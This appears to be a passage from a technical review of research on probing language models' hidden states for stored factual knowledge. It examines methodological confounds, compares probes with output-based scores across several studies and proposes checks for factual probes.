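Tao and colleagues argue that Hits@k measures stored knowledge because it ranks models differently than accuracy does. They attribute the high scores of newer models to broader training data. But Llama 3 also has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, four times as many as Llama 2, so more of its tokens are long enough to match an answer by accident. Tao and colleagues don't report how often each list of tokens matches the gold answer to some other question, which would show how many matches are accidental. Ruscio and Thompson did compare the right first token with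 decoys, and found it readable in only about 25 to 31% of failures.

The evidence for the "unsure" filter is firmer, because its results are measured by complete correct answers. When a model answers "unsure", the filter goes through its most probable tokens and discards any that begin with "uns", have fewer than three characters or are stop words such as "the". It then adds the most probable remaining token to the prompt and lets the model continue. For the most popular DBpedia subjects, this raised accuracy by an average of about 4.5 points across nine models. The largest gain was 11.8 points, for Llama-3-70B, whose accuracy roughly doubled. On questions about films, most gains were below 2 points.

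A model that declines to answer can sometimes produce the right answer if it has to give one. More than half of Llama-3-8B's responses to the DBpedia questions were "unsure", empty or otherwise uninformative, so allowing such replies can widen a measured gap considerably. But the filter also turns many refusals into wrong answers, and Tao and colleagues don't report how many. They present the filter as a way to measure suppressed answers and advise against treating it as a finished method.

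### Why a cut-off can't change a ranking

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already present in the output logits. For their logic problems, the evidence is good. It doesn't transfer directly to the closed-book results of Gekhman and colleagues, whose measure, K, compares the scores of answers to the same question. Subtracting a cut-off τ from every score leaves the order as it was:

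if s(a) > s(b), then s(a) − τ > s(b) − τ

Moving the cut-off doesn't change how the model ranks answers, so K, K*, the AUC and the top answer stay the same. A model that accepted every answer can end up accepting only half of them, but "Volvo Buses" will still rank below "BMW Group".

Gekhman and colleagues had in effect already applied this correction. Their P(True) is the sigmoid of the logit of A minus the logit of B. The sigmoid always increases, so P(True) ranks answers in the same order as that difference. Their probe therefore outperformed the baseline that Villuri and colleagues recommend. On logic problems, probes' lead over that baseline almost vanished at 8 billion parameters, but on closed-book questions, models of about that size still had relative gaps in K of 14% to 57%.

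This argument covers only a shift that is the same for every answer. A model might give a famous company a higher P(True) than an obscure one whatever the question, and correcting for that would change the ranking. For the Volvo B58, P(True) is 0.941 for "BMW" (a logit of 2.77) and 0.926 for "Volvo" (2.53). If the logit for "BMW" were 0.3 too high on every question about vehicles, subtracting 0.3 would put "Volvo" ahead. One could estimate these biases by asking about each answer with the subject removed from the question. Gekhman and colleagues don't report such a correction.

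Better prompts can also change the ranking, as reasoning did on the logic problems. Gekhman and colleagues used a P(True) prompt that had no worked examples and didn't allow reasoning, so their external scores probably understate what the models can express.

### The same labels for the probe and the model

The strongest objection to the closed-book gap is that the probe learned from 4,000 labelled answers and P(True) from none.

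Two comparisons would be fairer, but Gekhman and colleagues report neither. The first is to put the probe's training pairs into the P(True) prompt as worked examples. The second is to fine-tune the model on those pairs to write A or B. Either way, one would then compute K on the original candidate answers.

Liu, Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of comparison with LLaMA2-7b-chat, but for labelling single answers, not for ranking answers to one question. They fine-tuned the model on the probe's own training data. The model also judged answers after seeing a few examples in the prompt. On three sets of closed-book questions, with training data from each set included, the share of answers labelled correctly was:

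| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on answer probability | 56.7% | 70.5% | 85.2% |
| Model's judgement, few-shot | 57.6% | 71.0% | 84.3% |
| Linear probe | 67.3% | 74.5% | 82.8% |
| Fine-tuned model's judgement | 70.2% | 76.8% | 83.9% |

The probe scores almost 10 points higher than the few-shot judgement on Natural Questions and 3.5 points higher on TriviaQA, but slightly lower on SciQ. The fine-tuned model beats the probe on all three, by 1 to 3 points. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the false answers for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, so both trained methods may have learned to recognise its style. That could explain why the probe beats the few-shot judgement only on those two datasets.

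The gap also depends on the model. On eight datasets of kinds not in the probes' training data, the better of Liu, Chen and colleagues' two probes beat the best output method by 12.8 points for Mistral-7B, 5.7 for LLaMA2-7b-chat and 1.2 for LLaMA2-13b-chat. Mistral-7B is the only one of the three without chat training, and it was poor at judging answers when asked. This fits the closed-book study, where Llama's gap was small because P(True) worked well for it.

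Fine-tuning can change what a model computes internally as well as how it answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues applied a probe fitted to the original LLaMA2-7b-chat, unchanged, to the hidden states of the fine-tuned model. The probe's accuracy rose from 69.2% to 75.2%, because fine-tuning had made correct and incorrect answers easier to separate inside the model. A fine-tuned judge could therefore close a gap by computing something new rather than by using information the original model already had. This may also be true of the fine-tuned GPT2-XL that beat a probe on two of three datasets.

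Few-shot prompting is a cleaner test because it doesn't change the model's weights, and P(True) with worked examples would still count as an external score of the same model. The number of labels needn't be an obstacle, since Liu, Chen and colleagues' probes did about as well with 10 examples per dataset as with 800, and a few hundred short answers fit easily into current models' prompts.

Another way to even out the labels is to train a classifier on the output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* did this for cybersecurity questions, combining the text of the question and answer, the output probabilities and the agreement between repeated samples. When the classifier also used the full text of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to multiple-choice questions, the gain in AUC from adding hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039 (95% confidence interval 0.026 to 0.052). This test, too,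 compares answers across questions, so it doesn't show how K would change.

A trained classifier could also use far more of the output than P(True), which uses the logits of only two tokens. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave three models pictures and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether there was a blue sphere. The logits of "Yes" and "No" held little information beyond what affected the answer. But linear classifiers given a longer list of the most probable tokens could also identify the sphere's size and material, which the question hadn't mentioned. A longer list might also help to judge a factual answer, though these questions were about images.

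Taken to its limit, this blurs the line between internal and external scores. The logits are the final hidden state multiplied by a matrix with many more rows than the hidden state has entries, so one could normally recover the final hidden state from the exact probabilities of all tokens. Gekhman and colleagues define an external score as any function of the output probabilities, so a linear probe on the last layer would strictly count as external too. Only information that the model drops before its last layer would then be hidden. They measured something narrower, the probe's lead over three particular ways of reading the output, none of which was trained on labels.

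## What a probe may have learned instead of the answer

A probe learns to use whatever features of the hidden states best predict the labels. If wrong answers tend to be short, a probe can score well by detecting length, without any information about the facts. Hidden states contain many other such cues, including the topic and wording of the text. To test for a shortcut, researchers can train a second classifier on the suspected cue alone and compare its accuracy with the probe's.

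### Answers that are visibly wrong

Before testing models on yes-or-no logic problems, Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions themselves. Probes on the hidden states seemed to predict which conclusions were correct. The researchers then fitted a classifier to ten features of the written text, such as its length, its format and how complete it was. These are the AUCs on new problems:

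| How the answers were labelled | Ten visible features | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Judged by language models, strict standard | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Judged by language models, lenient standard | 0.970 | 0.837 |

The last two rows are for a model with 4 billion parameters. The models often failed by writing a fragment or half a conclusion, so one could tell an answer was wrong without checking its logic. Adding the hidden states to the ten features didn't improve the predictions.

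A probe AUC of 0.82 is no evidence that hidden states contain information about correctness beyond length and format, because a ten-feature classifier that uses only length and format reaches 0.95. In the reranking test on a looped model, a selector based on length and format did as well as the probe. Hidden states may still contain such information, and the first probe may have missed it because it had to fit far more weights than the classifier from the same answers.

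Villuri and colleagues found the same issue with probes applied before the answer begins. Four measures of a problem's difficulty, including its number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success on new problems better than any of these probes did.

Another control removes the question and leaves only the answer. In the yes-or-no version of the logic task, some false conclusions were negated versions of true ones. A probe still detected these without the premises, with an AUC of 0.933, perhaps because a negated sentence often sounds implausible by itself. Other false conclusions used the same words as the true one but swapped who did what. For these, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. An average over all the false conclusions hides this difference. The equivalent control for a factual question would be to show the model only "Volvo Buses", without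 asking who makes the B58.

### Short answers give less away

Text features did much worse on a factual task. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answer 7,227 TriviaQA questions. They told the model not to give explanations, so its answers were typically one to three tokens long. They then showed the model its answer, asked whether it was correct, and asked for a second answer. Their probe used the hidden state at the line break after the first answer, before they asked the model to check it.

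The text-only baseline had 202 features: weighted counts of 100 terms in the questions and 100 in the answers, plus the length of each. These are the AUCs:

| What the classifier predicts | Text only | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model will call its answer correct | 0.564 | 0.986 |
| Whether the model will change its answer | 0.564 | 0.921 |
| Whether the second answer will be correct | 0.585 | 0.614 |

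The probe is far ahead in the first two rows, but those rows concern what the model does next. The third row is the closest to measuring stored knowledge, and there the probe leads by only 0.03. The probe's figure in that row comes from 856 questions on which the model's first answer was wrong and the model changed it, so the margin of error is about 0.04 either way. Kumaran and colleagues don't say whether the text-only figure covers the same questions.

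A probe may just be detecting question difficulty. One study checked for this by sampling 20 more answers to each question and using the share of correct ones to measure how well the model knew the fact. The probe still improved predictions when this measure was included.

The contrast with the logic problems is probably due mainly to answer length. A conclusion can break off halfway, but a name of one to three tokens has little room for visible faults. The features also differ, since Villuri and colleagues chose theirs to capture completeness, while 100 terms can't cover the names in thousands of trivia answers. The weak result makes it unlikely that the probe relies on length or common words, but it could still rely on other cues, such as whether the answer is a famous name.

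Kumaran and colleagues also did not use the text to predict whether the first answer was correct, which is the usual target for a factual probe. Text might predict correctness better, since some words in a question suggest that its topic is obscure.

Refusals and empty answers are the most obvious cues in factual tests. Orgad and colleagues removed both from their error-detection data, because a probe could otherwise score well just by recognising that the model hadn't answered.

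### Labels that depend on wording

Keyword matching accepts an answer that shares enough words with the reference answer. In the logic audit, it counted 15.7% of the written conclusions as correct. Villuri and colleagues had two language models judge the conclusions independently. The judges agreed on 99 to 100% of them, and only 5.5% were correct under the strict standard. So at least 65% of the conclusions that keyword matching accepted were wrong.

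This kind of error can create a signal for a probe to find. Suppose that half of the answers are long, and that long and short answers are equally likely to be correct. Long answers contain more words, so keyword matching accepts 28% of them and only 4% of the short ones. Then 87.5% of the accepted answers are long, compared with 42.9% of the rejected ones. If a probe detects only whether an answer is long,

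AUC = 0.5 + (0.875 − 0.429) / 2 ≈ 0.72

With accurate labels, the same probe would have an AUC of 0.5. Testing it on new problems doesn't reveal the mistake if their labels also come from keyword matching. Villuri and colleagues found that the false signal persisted in such tests.

Factual answers are easier to label, but only if they are short. Kumaran and colleagues found that exact matching gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93.2% of first answers and 83.8% of second answers, which often contained reasoning or hedging. Orgad and colleagues mostly accepted a response if it contained the gold answer before any wrong alternative. They checked this rule by hand and found it accurate in almost all cases, except on one dataset, where they used a language model instead.

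Orgad and colleagues' way of finding the exact answer may also leak whether a response is correct, because they use a language model only when text matching can't find the gold answer. If the language model tends to include a title or a full stop that text matching leaves out, the probe could separate correct from incorrect responses by the kind of token it reads. They used two methods to save computation, and using the language model for every response would remove the problem. The leak probably doesn't explain most of the benefit of reading the exact answer, because the lowest logit, a score that isn't trained on labels, improved almost as much at the same tokens.

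### Cues that don't transfer

A probe that detects correctness in general should work on data it wasn't trained on. One trained on TruthfulQA didn't, with only 54% accuracy on other datasets. Orgad and colleagues tested this more broadly by training a probe on each of ten datasets and testing it on all the others. Three of the datasets test recall of facts: TriviaQA, a version of HotpotQA (whose questions combine several facts), and questions about who played which role in a film. The others include arithmetic, film reviews, ambiguous pronouns and questions that come with a passage.

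For Mistral-7B-Instruct, most of the AUCs were above 0.5, but they are weaker evidence for a general signal of truth than they appear, because two choices in the test raised them. Orgad and colleagues counted an AUC of 0.3 as 0.7, to allow for a signal that is reversed in another dataset, so no result could fall below 0.5. They also chose the layer and token that worked best on the dataset being tested.

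Subtracting the AUC of a simple output score, the lowest logit among the exact answer's tokens, from the probe's AUC removed most of the apparent transfer between datasets. A probe trained on one dataset rarely beat this score on another. Such a probe may mainly detect the model's confidence, which one can already measure from the output.

The three sets of factual questions were an exception. Probes trained on one of them worked on the others, beyond what the logits could explain. The same was true among the tasks that need common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate signals of truth for different skills. On factual questions, though, the probes may instead have learned to recognise obscure names, which would help with trivia and film roles but not with arithmetic. Each question in this test has only one answer, so the results can't distinguish between the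 two explanations.

How much the hidden states add also depends on which output score researchers use for comparison. These are the AUCs on TriviaQA when probes are trained and tested on the same dataset:

| Model | Probe | Lowest logit in the answer | Lowest probability in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
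| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

For the two base models, the lowest token probability detects errors as well as the probe does and needs no labelled examples. A probability can be more informative than a logit because it depends on the other tokens' logits too. A logit of 20 means little if another token's logit is 19. On the other two factual datasets, the base models' probes outperform the lowest probability by 0.02 to 0.06.

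The probes' AUCs are nearly the same for all four models, and the variation is mostly in the output scores. Instruction tuning may have made the output probabilities a worse guide to correctness while leaving the hidden states about as informative. This reading is tentative because it rests on only two pairs of models, but it fits the closed-book results, where the size of the gap depended heavily on how well P(True) worked for each model.

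### False statements that a model finds plausible

Many early probing results come from sentences made by filling in templates. To get a false sentence, researchers replaced the correct value with a random one, which produced statements like "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A model gives such a sentence a very low probability, so a probe could label it false just because it is unlikely.

Servedio and colleagues rebuilt five topics of this dataset to remove that cue. They measured how unlikely a sentence was under a model by its perplexity, 1 divided by the length-normalised likelihood. For each true sentence, they tried every alternative value in the template. They kept the true sentence only if its perplexity was in the lowest 10%, as a sign that the model had learned the fact. They then drew the false sentence from alternatives with a perplexity less than 1.1 times that of the true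 one. In the new dataset, the false sentences often had lower perplexity than the true ones.

Each probe was trained on all but one topic and tested on the topic left out. Average accuracy at the best layer fell from 83% on the original sentences to 77% on the new ones for Llama 2-7B, and from 72% to 64% for OPT-6.7B. Plausibility therefore explains part of the original accuracy, but for Llama 2 most of the accuracy above chance remains. Accuracy fell the most on sentences about animals, from 79% to 63% for Llama 2, although the new set has only 116 of them.

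Wording alone doesn't seem to reveal whether these sentences are true either. Servedio and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to BERT, an older and much smaller language model, and the probe labelled only 54% of the original sentences correctly. BERT contains some factual information, so this isn't purely a test of wording, but any easy verbal cue should have raised this probe's accuracy too.

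Probes did much worse on the statements that the models had written for TriviaQA, where accuracy at Llama 2's best layer averaged 59%. A probe could gain little from detecting who wrote a statement or how hard the question was, because the same model wrote roughly equal numbers of true and false answers to each question. The questions came from 14 quiz websites, and Servedio and colleagues tested each probe on a website left out of its training. Accuracy ranged from 54% to 65% by website, and adjusting the cut-off between true and false didn't improve it.

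Orgad and colleagues' probes had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.85 on TriviaQA. By the bell-curve conversion, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to correctly labelling about 77% of answers, 18 points above Servedio and colleagues' 59%. Much of that difference could come from question difficulty, which Servedio and colleagues largely controlled for and Orgad and colleagues didn't. Servedio and colleagues also used older models and less training data, which could matter as well.

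### When the probe does the calculation

A probe might also work out the answer from the question. Addition is the clearest case, because the question contains everything needed to find the answer. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, 800 additions of three-digit numbers with sums below 1,000. The model got about half wrong, but probes on its last layers' hidden states at the equals sign predicted the first digit of the correct sum with more than 90% accuracy.

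This could mean that the model had computed the right digit and then written a wrong one. But the hidden state may also contain the two numbers, and a linear classifier can add. Suppose the hidden state encodes each number along a direction, so that a weighted sum of its entries gives their total, s. The classifier gives each possible first digit k the score

score(k) = k × s/100 − k(k + 1)/2

and picks the highest. For 327 + 171 = 498, the digit 4 scores 9.92 and the digit 5 scores 9.90. For 327 + 175 = 502, the digit 5 wins by 10.10 to 10.08. The same few weights work for every addition of this kind, including ones that weren't in the training data.

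Sun and colleagues tested this possibility at layer 5 of the model's 26 layers, where small neural-network probes could read each of the six digits in the question with 88 to 100% accuracy. If the probes were doing the addition themselves, they should have been able to predict the sum at this layer too, but they could do so accurately only in much deeper layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes weren't simply solving the problem. They think it more likely that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the right answer than that they read a clean copy of it from the hidden states.

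Their linear regression probe performed poorly at every layer, which also counts against the simple shortcut described above. If a weighted sum of the hidden state gave s, linear regression could learn to predict s/100 − 0.5 and round it to get the first digit. Still, the layer-5 test isn't conclusive. Reading six digits with separate networks is easier than learning to combine them from 560 training examples, so a probe could fail at layer 5 and still finish the calculation in deeper layers, where the model has already done most of it. A more direct control would be to train the same probe on the two numbers alone and see whether it learns to add.

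Probes trained to detect errors in plain additions also detected errors in the addition steps of word problems, with about 85% accuracy. This transfer doesn't rule out that the probes had learned to add, since such a probe would also work on both kinds of problem.

Facts are hard for a probe to work out from its training labels, because no general rule gives the name of someone's spouse and those labels are about other people. If a probe ranks the right spouse first more often than chance and visible cues would explain, most of the information must come from the model.

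A probe can still learn patterns that help it pick out correct answers without knowledge of the specific fact. Spouses often share a surname, and authors usually have names that fit the language of their books. Gekhman and colleagues made these patterns less useful by taking the wrong answers from the model's own samples, which often fit the patterns too. A probe could also learn to score common answers highly, such as a large record label that is right for many artists, even if no training question appears in the test.

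### Five checks for a factual probe

A careful study of hidden knowledge would take these steps:

1. Split the data by question, and keep people, works and companies in the test set out of the training set, including as answers.
2. Have a person or a language model judge the answers, check a sample by hand, and locate the answer in the same way whether or not it is correct.
3. Fit a classifier to the text alone, and another probe to the answer without the question.
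4. Compare the probe with several output scores on the same tokens, and use the same labels to fit them where possible.
5. Measure how well the probe ranks different answers to the same question.

The table shows how far the main factual studies go. The row for Servedio and colleagues covers only the statements that models wrote for TriviaQA.

| Study | Split | Labels | Text-only baseline | Output-score baseline | Ranking within a question |
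|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, TruthfulQA | Random answers | Written by people | No | Yes | For the model, not the probe |
| Liu and colleagues, *Cognitive Dissonance* | By question | From the datasets | No | Yes | Two options |
| Orgad and colleagues | By question | Mostly text matching, checked by hand | No | Yes | In reranking only |
| Gekhman and colleagues | By question, without reversed questions | Language model, checked by hand | No | Yes, not fitted to labels | Yes |
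| Servedio and colleagues | By quiz website | Language model | No | No | No, but true and false answers to the same questions |
| Kumaran and colleagues | By question | Language model, compared with text matching | Yes, for other targets | Yes | No |

None of these studies takes all five steps in full. Gekhman and colleagues come closest, and their main omission is a text-only baseline. This would be easy to add because they already have labels for every candidate answer. They could fit a classifier to the text of the 4,000 training answers, use it to rank the test candidates, and compute its K. This would also help address the objection that the gold answers they inserted look different from the model's own. If the classifier's K were close to 0.5, the wording of the answers could explain little of the probe's lead over P(True). If it were close to the probe's K, the 40% gap would have little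 support.

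## Which facts show the largest gaps

Averages over a whole dataset don't show which facts a model has stored but fails to write, so researchers have broken down their results by the type of mistake, the subject of the question, how well known the fact is, and the direction in which the question asks for it. The gaps differ across these groups, but some of the largest are partly due to how the researchers sorted the questions.

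### Sorting questions by thirty answers

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the questions by the mix of answers. They did this for Mistral-7B (2023), Llama-3-8B (2024) and the instruction-tuned version of each.

| Type of question | Rule for the 30 answers |
|---|---|
| Mostly right | At least half are correct, but not all |
| Mostly wrong | At least half give the same wrong answer, but the correct one also appears |
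| Two competing answers | A correct and a wrong answer each appear at least 5 times, and their counts differ by at most 5 |
| Many answers | More than 10 different answers, with the correct one among them |
| Mostly refusals | At least half decline to answer |

Other types cover questions where all or none of the samples are correct, so choosing among them makes no difference. Together, the types account for 96% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's errors on TriviaQA.

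When asked who became famous for extravagant hats, jewellery and dresses after her first US film musical in 1940, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered "Betty Grable" 27 times and the correct answer, "Carmen Miranda", once, so the question counts as mostly wrong. When asked which letter appears in none of the names of the 50 US states, the model answered Q, which is correct, 15 times and X 15 times. The rules for these categories overlap, so this question counts as mostly right, mostly wrong and having two competing answers.

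Each cell in the table gives two accuracies, first for a random pick from the 30 samples and then for the sample that the probe scores highest.

| Type of question | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | 84% → 91% | 87% → 95% | 83% → 89% | 86% → 92% |
| Two competing answers | 36% → 54% | 42% → 66% | 45% → 78% | 42% → 60% |
| Many answers | 21% → 38% | 34% → 54% | 19% → 56% | 28% → 52% |
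| Mostly wrong | 20% → 27% | 18% → 35% | 15% → 53% | 22% → 43% |
| Mostly refusals | 4% → 13% | 7% → 16% | 6% → 28% | 5% → 27% |

### How much comes from resampling

On questions the Mistral-7B base model mostly answers wrong, most of the probe's gain over greedy decoding comes from resampling. Greedy decoding is right 3% of the time, a randomly picked sample 20%, and the sample picked by the probe 27%. Resampling therefore accounts for 17 of the 24 points gained, and the probe for the other 7.

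This follows from how the questions were sorted. The mostly wrong questions are those where the model's usual answer is wrong. Greedy decoding tends to produce that answer, so almost any method that sometimes returns a different one will do better. A majority vote scores exactly 0 on these questions. On the mostly right questions, departing from the usual answer lowers accuracy. Greedy decoding is right 98% of the time, the probe 91% and a random pick 84%. The gains and losses roughly cancel for this model, so reranking didn't improve its overall accuracy.

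For Mistral-7B-Instruct, much more of the gain comes from the probe. Orgad and colleagues describe gains of 30 to 40 points for some types. Compared with greedy decoding, their figures give 42 points on mostly wrong questions, 46 on two competing answers and 33 on many answers. Compared with a random pick, the probe still leads by 38, 33 and 37 points. (Their text credits the gain on many answers to questions where the correct answer never appears, but the probe scores 0 on those, as any method must.)

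Orgad and colleagues conclude that the probe helps most where the model shows no preference for the correct answer. In points that is true, but on the mostly right questions a random pick already does so well that at most 13 to 17 points are available. A fairer comparison is the share of the possible gain:

share recovered = (probe − random pick) / (100% − random pick)

By this measure, the probes for three of the four models do worse on the mostly wrong questions than on the mostly right ones. Mistral-7B's probe recovers 9% of the possible gain on the mostly wrong questions and 44% on the mostly right ones. The shares are 21% and 62% for Llama-3-8B, and 27% and 43% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Only Mistral-7B-Instruct's probe does better on the mostly wrong questions, with 45% against 35%. The pattern in the other three models would be expected if the probes partly follow how likely an answer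 is, since doing so helps when the common answer is right but hurts when it is wrong.

The gain on questions where most samples were refusals may have little to do with facts. If 80% of the samples were refusals and 6% were correct, a random pick among the samples that weren't refusals would be right 30% of the time. That is slightly higher than the probes' accuracy for the two instruction-tuned models, so the gain may come only from avoiding refusals.

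### Confident errors are hard to recognise

Using the probe only on questions the model mostly answers wrong would help, but you can't identify those questions from the samples. Even if the same answer appears in 27 of 30 samples, it could be right or wrong.

The hidden states don't reveal this reliably either. Orgad and colleagues trained further probes to predict the type of question from the hidden states of the greedy answer. The AUCs across the four models were:

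| What the probe has to recognise | AUC on TriviaQA |
|---|---|
| Many different answers | 0.84 to 0.90 |
| Mostly refusals | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| Consistently correct | 0.81 to 0.88 |
| Two competing answers | 0.61 to 0.68 |
| Consistently the same wrong answer | 0.59 to 0.67 |

The probes predict well whether a model will give many different answers to a question, but they often miss cases where it will repeat the same wrong answer. This may be because they mostly detect the model's confidence. If confidence is highest on questions the model consistently gets right and lowest on questions where its answers vary widely, consistent errors fall somewhere in between, and a linear probe can't easily separate the middle of a scale from both ends.

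The same kind of error leaves a larger gap outside factual recall. On the mostly wrong questions in Winobias, a test of ambiguous pronouns, the four probes picked the right answer 54 to 70% of the time, compared with 15 to 30% for a random pick. Those questions offer only two people to choose from, so rejecting the common answer is usually enough to find the right one. On a factual question, a probe that rejects a common wrong answer such as "Betty Grable" still has to identify the correct one, Carmen Miranda.

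### Spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors

Gekhman and colleagues measured K separately for four relations (spouse, manufacturer, record label and author), and the probe had the highest K on all four in each of their three main models. They discuss why the results differ between models, but not why they differ between relations.

Even a clear ranking of the relations would be hard to interpret, because the labels vary in quality and were least reliable for manufacturers. When a wrong answer is labelled correct, a probe is penalised for rightly giving it a low score, so these errors probably make the manufacturer gap look smaller than it is. The number of ways to word a correct answer also varies by relation. Exact matching finds 40% of the correct answers for record labels and 35% for authors, but about 20% for spouses and 19% for manufacturers. K for spouses and manufacturers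 therefore depends more on how a score treats variants of the same name.

For some relations, a probe might also use clues in the text, such as a surname that two spouses share. A later version of *Inside-Out* adds text-only baselines. Gekhman and colleagues trained some classifiers on the words of the question and answer, and others on the average of the model's vectors for those tokens before its first layer. They tested them on one correct and one incorrect answer per question. With Qwen3-32B (2025), the text classifiers labelled 49 to 51% of the answers correctly, no better than guessing, while the probe labelled 64.0% correctly.

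This makes it less likely that the probe relies on the wording of the answers, including the tidy form of the inserted gold answers if the test included those. But the probe could still rely on surnames shared by the question and answer. A classifier that counts words would have to learn each surname match separately, such as "Smith" with "Smith", and averaging the tokens hides most of the match. For questions about spouses, a feature recording whether the answer shares a word with the question would be a better test.

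In the later version, Gekhman and colleagues also report a smaller experiment on Qwen3-32B, which they present as evidence that larger models have hidden knowledge too.

For common misconceptions, the only breakdown by subject concerns steering. Li and colleagues (2023) compared its effect on LLaMA-7B across TruthfulQA's 38 categories and found no clear pattern in where it helped. With 817 questions, a category has about 21 on average, so its accuracy has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Only very large differences between categories such as law and health would have stood out. Steering also changes what a model writes, so even a clear pattern wouldn't show where probes most outperform generated answers.

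### Well-known and obscure facts

The best evidence on obscure facts comes from Calderon and colleagues, who tested 13 models from 2025 on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without using probes.

In the test for whether a model has stored a fact, the model receives the text of the Wikipedia page up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. It then either completes the sentence or answers a question that replaces it. A fact counts as stored if the model is right in more than half of eight samples on at least one of these two tasks. It counts as recalled only if the model, without the text, is right that often on each of four questions, two in each direction.

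The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored nearly all the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning, and 11 to 12% with it. Smaller models more often lacked the fact. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that were neither stored nor recalled fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. As the models grew, a larger share of the errors were failures to recall stored facts. A probe can't find a fact that the model never stored, and most probe studies use models of 10 billion parameters or fewer.

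The definitions themselves widen the difference between storage and recall. Storage requires success on one of two tasks, recall on all four. Suppose that a model passed each of the six with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. Then

share stored = 1 − 0.1² = 99%

share recalled = 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

Such a model would appear to fail on a third of the facts it had stored, even though it did equally well on every task. The actual effect is smaller because real results for the same fact are strongly related, but it still makes recall failures seem more common than they would with matching rules.

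This objection applies less to comparisons between facts, because the same rules apply to every fact. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. The last two rows of the table combine their figures for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
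| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Not stored, per 100 facts | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Stored but not recalled, per 100 facts | 34.7 | 15.3 |

Obscure facts have 5 more storage failures per 100 facts than popular ones, and about 19 more recall failures. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the model stores most obscure facts but has trouble recalling them, which fairly describes where the errors are. It is less clear that obscurity harms recall more than storage, because storage was close to 100% and had little room to vary. The model was 11 times as likely to have failed to store an obscure fact as a popular one but, among stored facts, only 2.4 times as likely to fail to recall an obscure one.

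Reasoning helps most with obscure facts. It raises Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for the least-viewed pages and 11.3 points for the most-viewed, narrowing the difference in recall from about 21 points to 12.5.

Probe results show the same pattern but are harder to interpret. In *LUMOS*, with five examples in the prompt, the probe's lead over OLMo 2's answers (2024 and 2025) was 16 points for entities that occur once in the training data and 5 to 9 points on the wider set of questions. But guessing alone would give the probe a 25-point lead, because it had two choices and the model had four. The lead could therefore grow for obscure facts simply because both are closer to guessing.

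### Questions asked in reverse

A model may name the Boardwalk as the club where the band Oasis played its first gig, but fail to say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The second question is reversed, because it asks for what the source text names first. Calderon and colleagues found lower recall on reversed questions for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% in reverse. Reasoning narrowed the difference from 9 points to 2.

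The disadvantage disappeared when the questions came with four options. Reversed questions were then easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the connection in both directions and fail only when they have to produce the name. But a model can also choose the right option by ruling out the other three, so success on a four-option question is weaker evidence of storage than it seems.

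Another possible explanation is how often names occur in the training data. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) attributes such asymmetries to one entity in a pair being much more frequent than the other. A reversed question often asks for the subject of the Wikipedia page, and if the page is about a little-known band, the model has to produce a rare name from a more familiar one. Models are also more likely to output common tokens whatever the question, so reversed questions may be difficult partly because their answers are obscure names.

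No comparable probe result exists for reversed questions. Gekhman and colleagues asked who wrote a book, for instance, but not which book a given author wrote.

### What results without probes say about probe gaps

Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out facts that seem accessible only through a model's internals. Their results support this in general. If a model completes a Wikipedia sentence correctly but fails on the plain question, the failure doesn't show that the fact is missing from its weights. A gap between a probe and the answers to one plainly worded question may therefore depend heavily on the prompt. Rephrasing the question probably won't close the gap by itself, because Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that closely followed the source text and more natural versions.

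Tests like these also work on closed models such as GPT-5, whose hidden states outside researchers can't read. But they don't show what a probe would find, because the 100 words of context change the hidden states as well as the answer. After the plain question, the hidden states may contain no trace of the right name, so that a probe would fail too, even though the model would produce the name in another context.

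A probe that scores candidate answers also has an easier task than recall, because it reads the hidden state after the model has processed the right name. The task is closer to what Calderon and colleagues call recognition, identifying the correct fact among alternatives. Their results on reversed questions therefore suggest that a probe should outperform written answers by more on these questions than on direct ones. Its advantage over P(True) need not be larger on reversed questions, because P(True) also gives the model the proposed answer.

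The Gemma 3 models would allow a direct test because their weights are public. Researchers could sort the same 2,150 facts by whether Gemma 3 27B has stored them and whether it can recall them, and compute K for a probe and for P(True) in each group. If the probe's lead were largest for facts the model has stored but can't recall, both methods would be identifying the same hidden facts. A similar lead on facts the model failed to reproduce even with the Wikipedia text would suggest that the probe was relying on something else, or that the storage test misses many facts.
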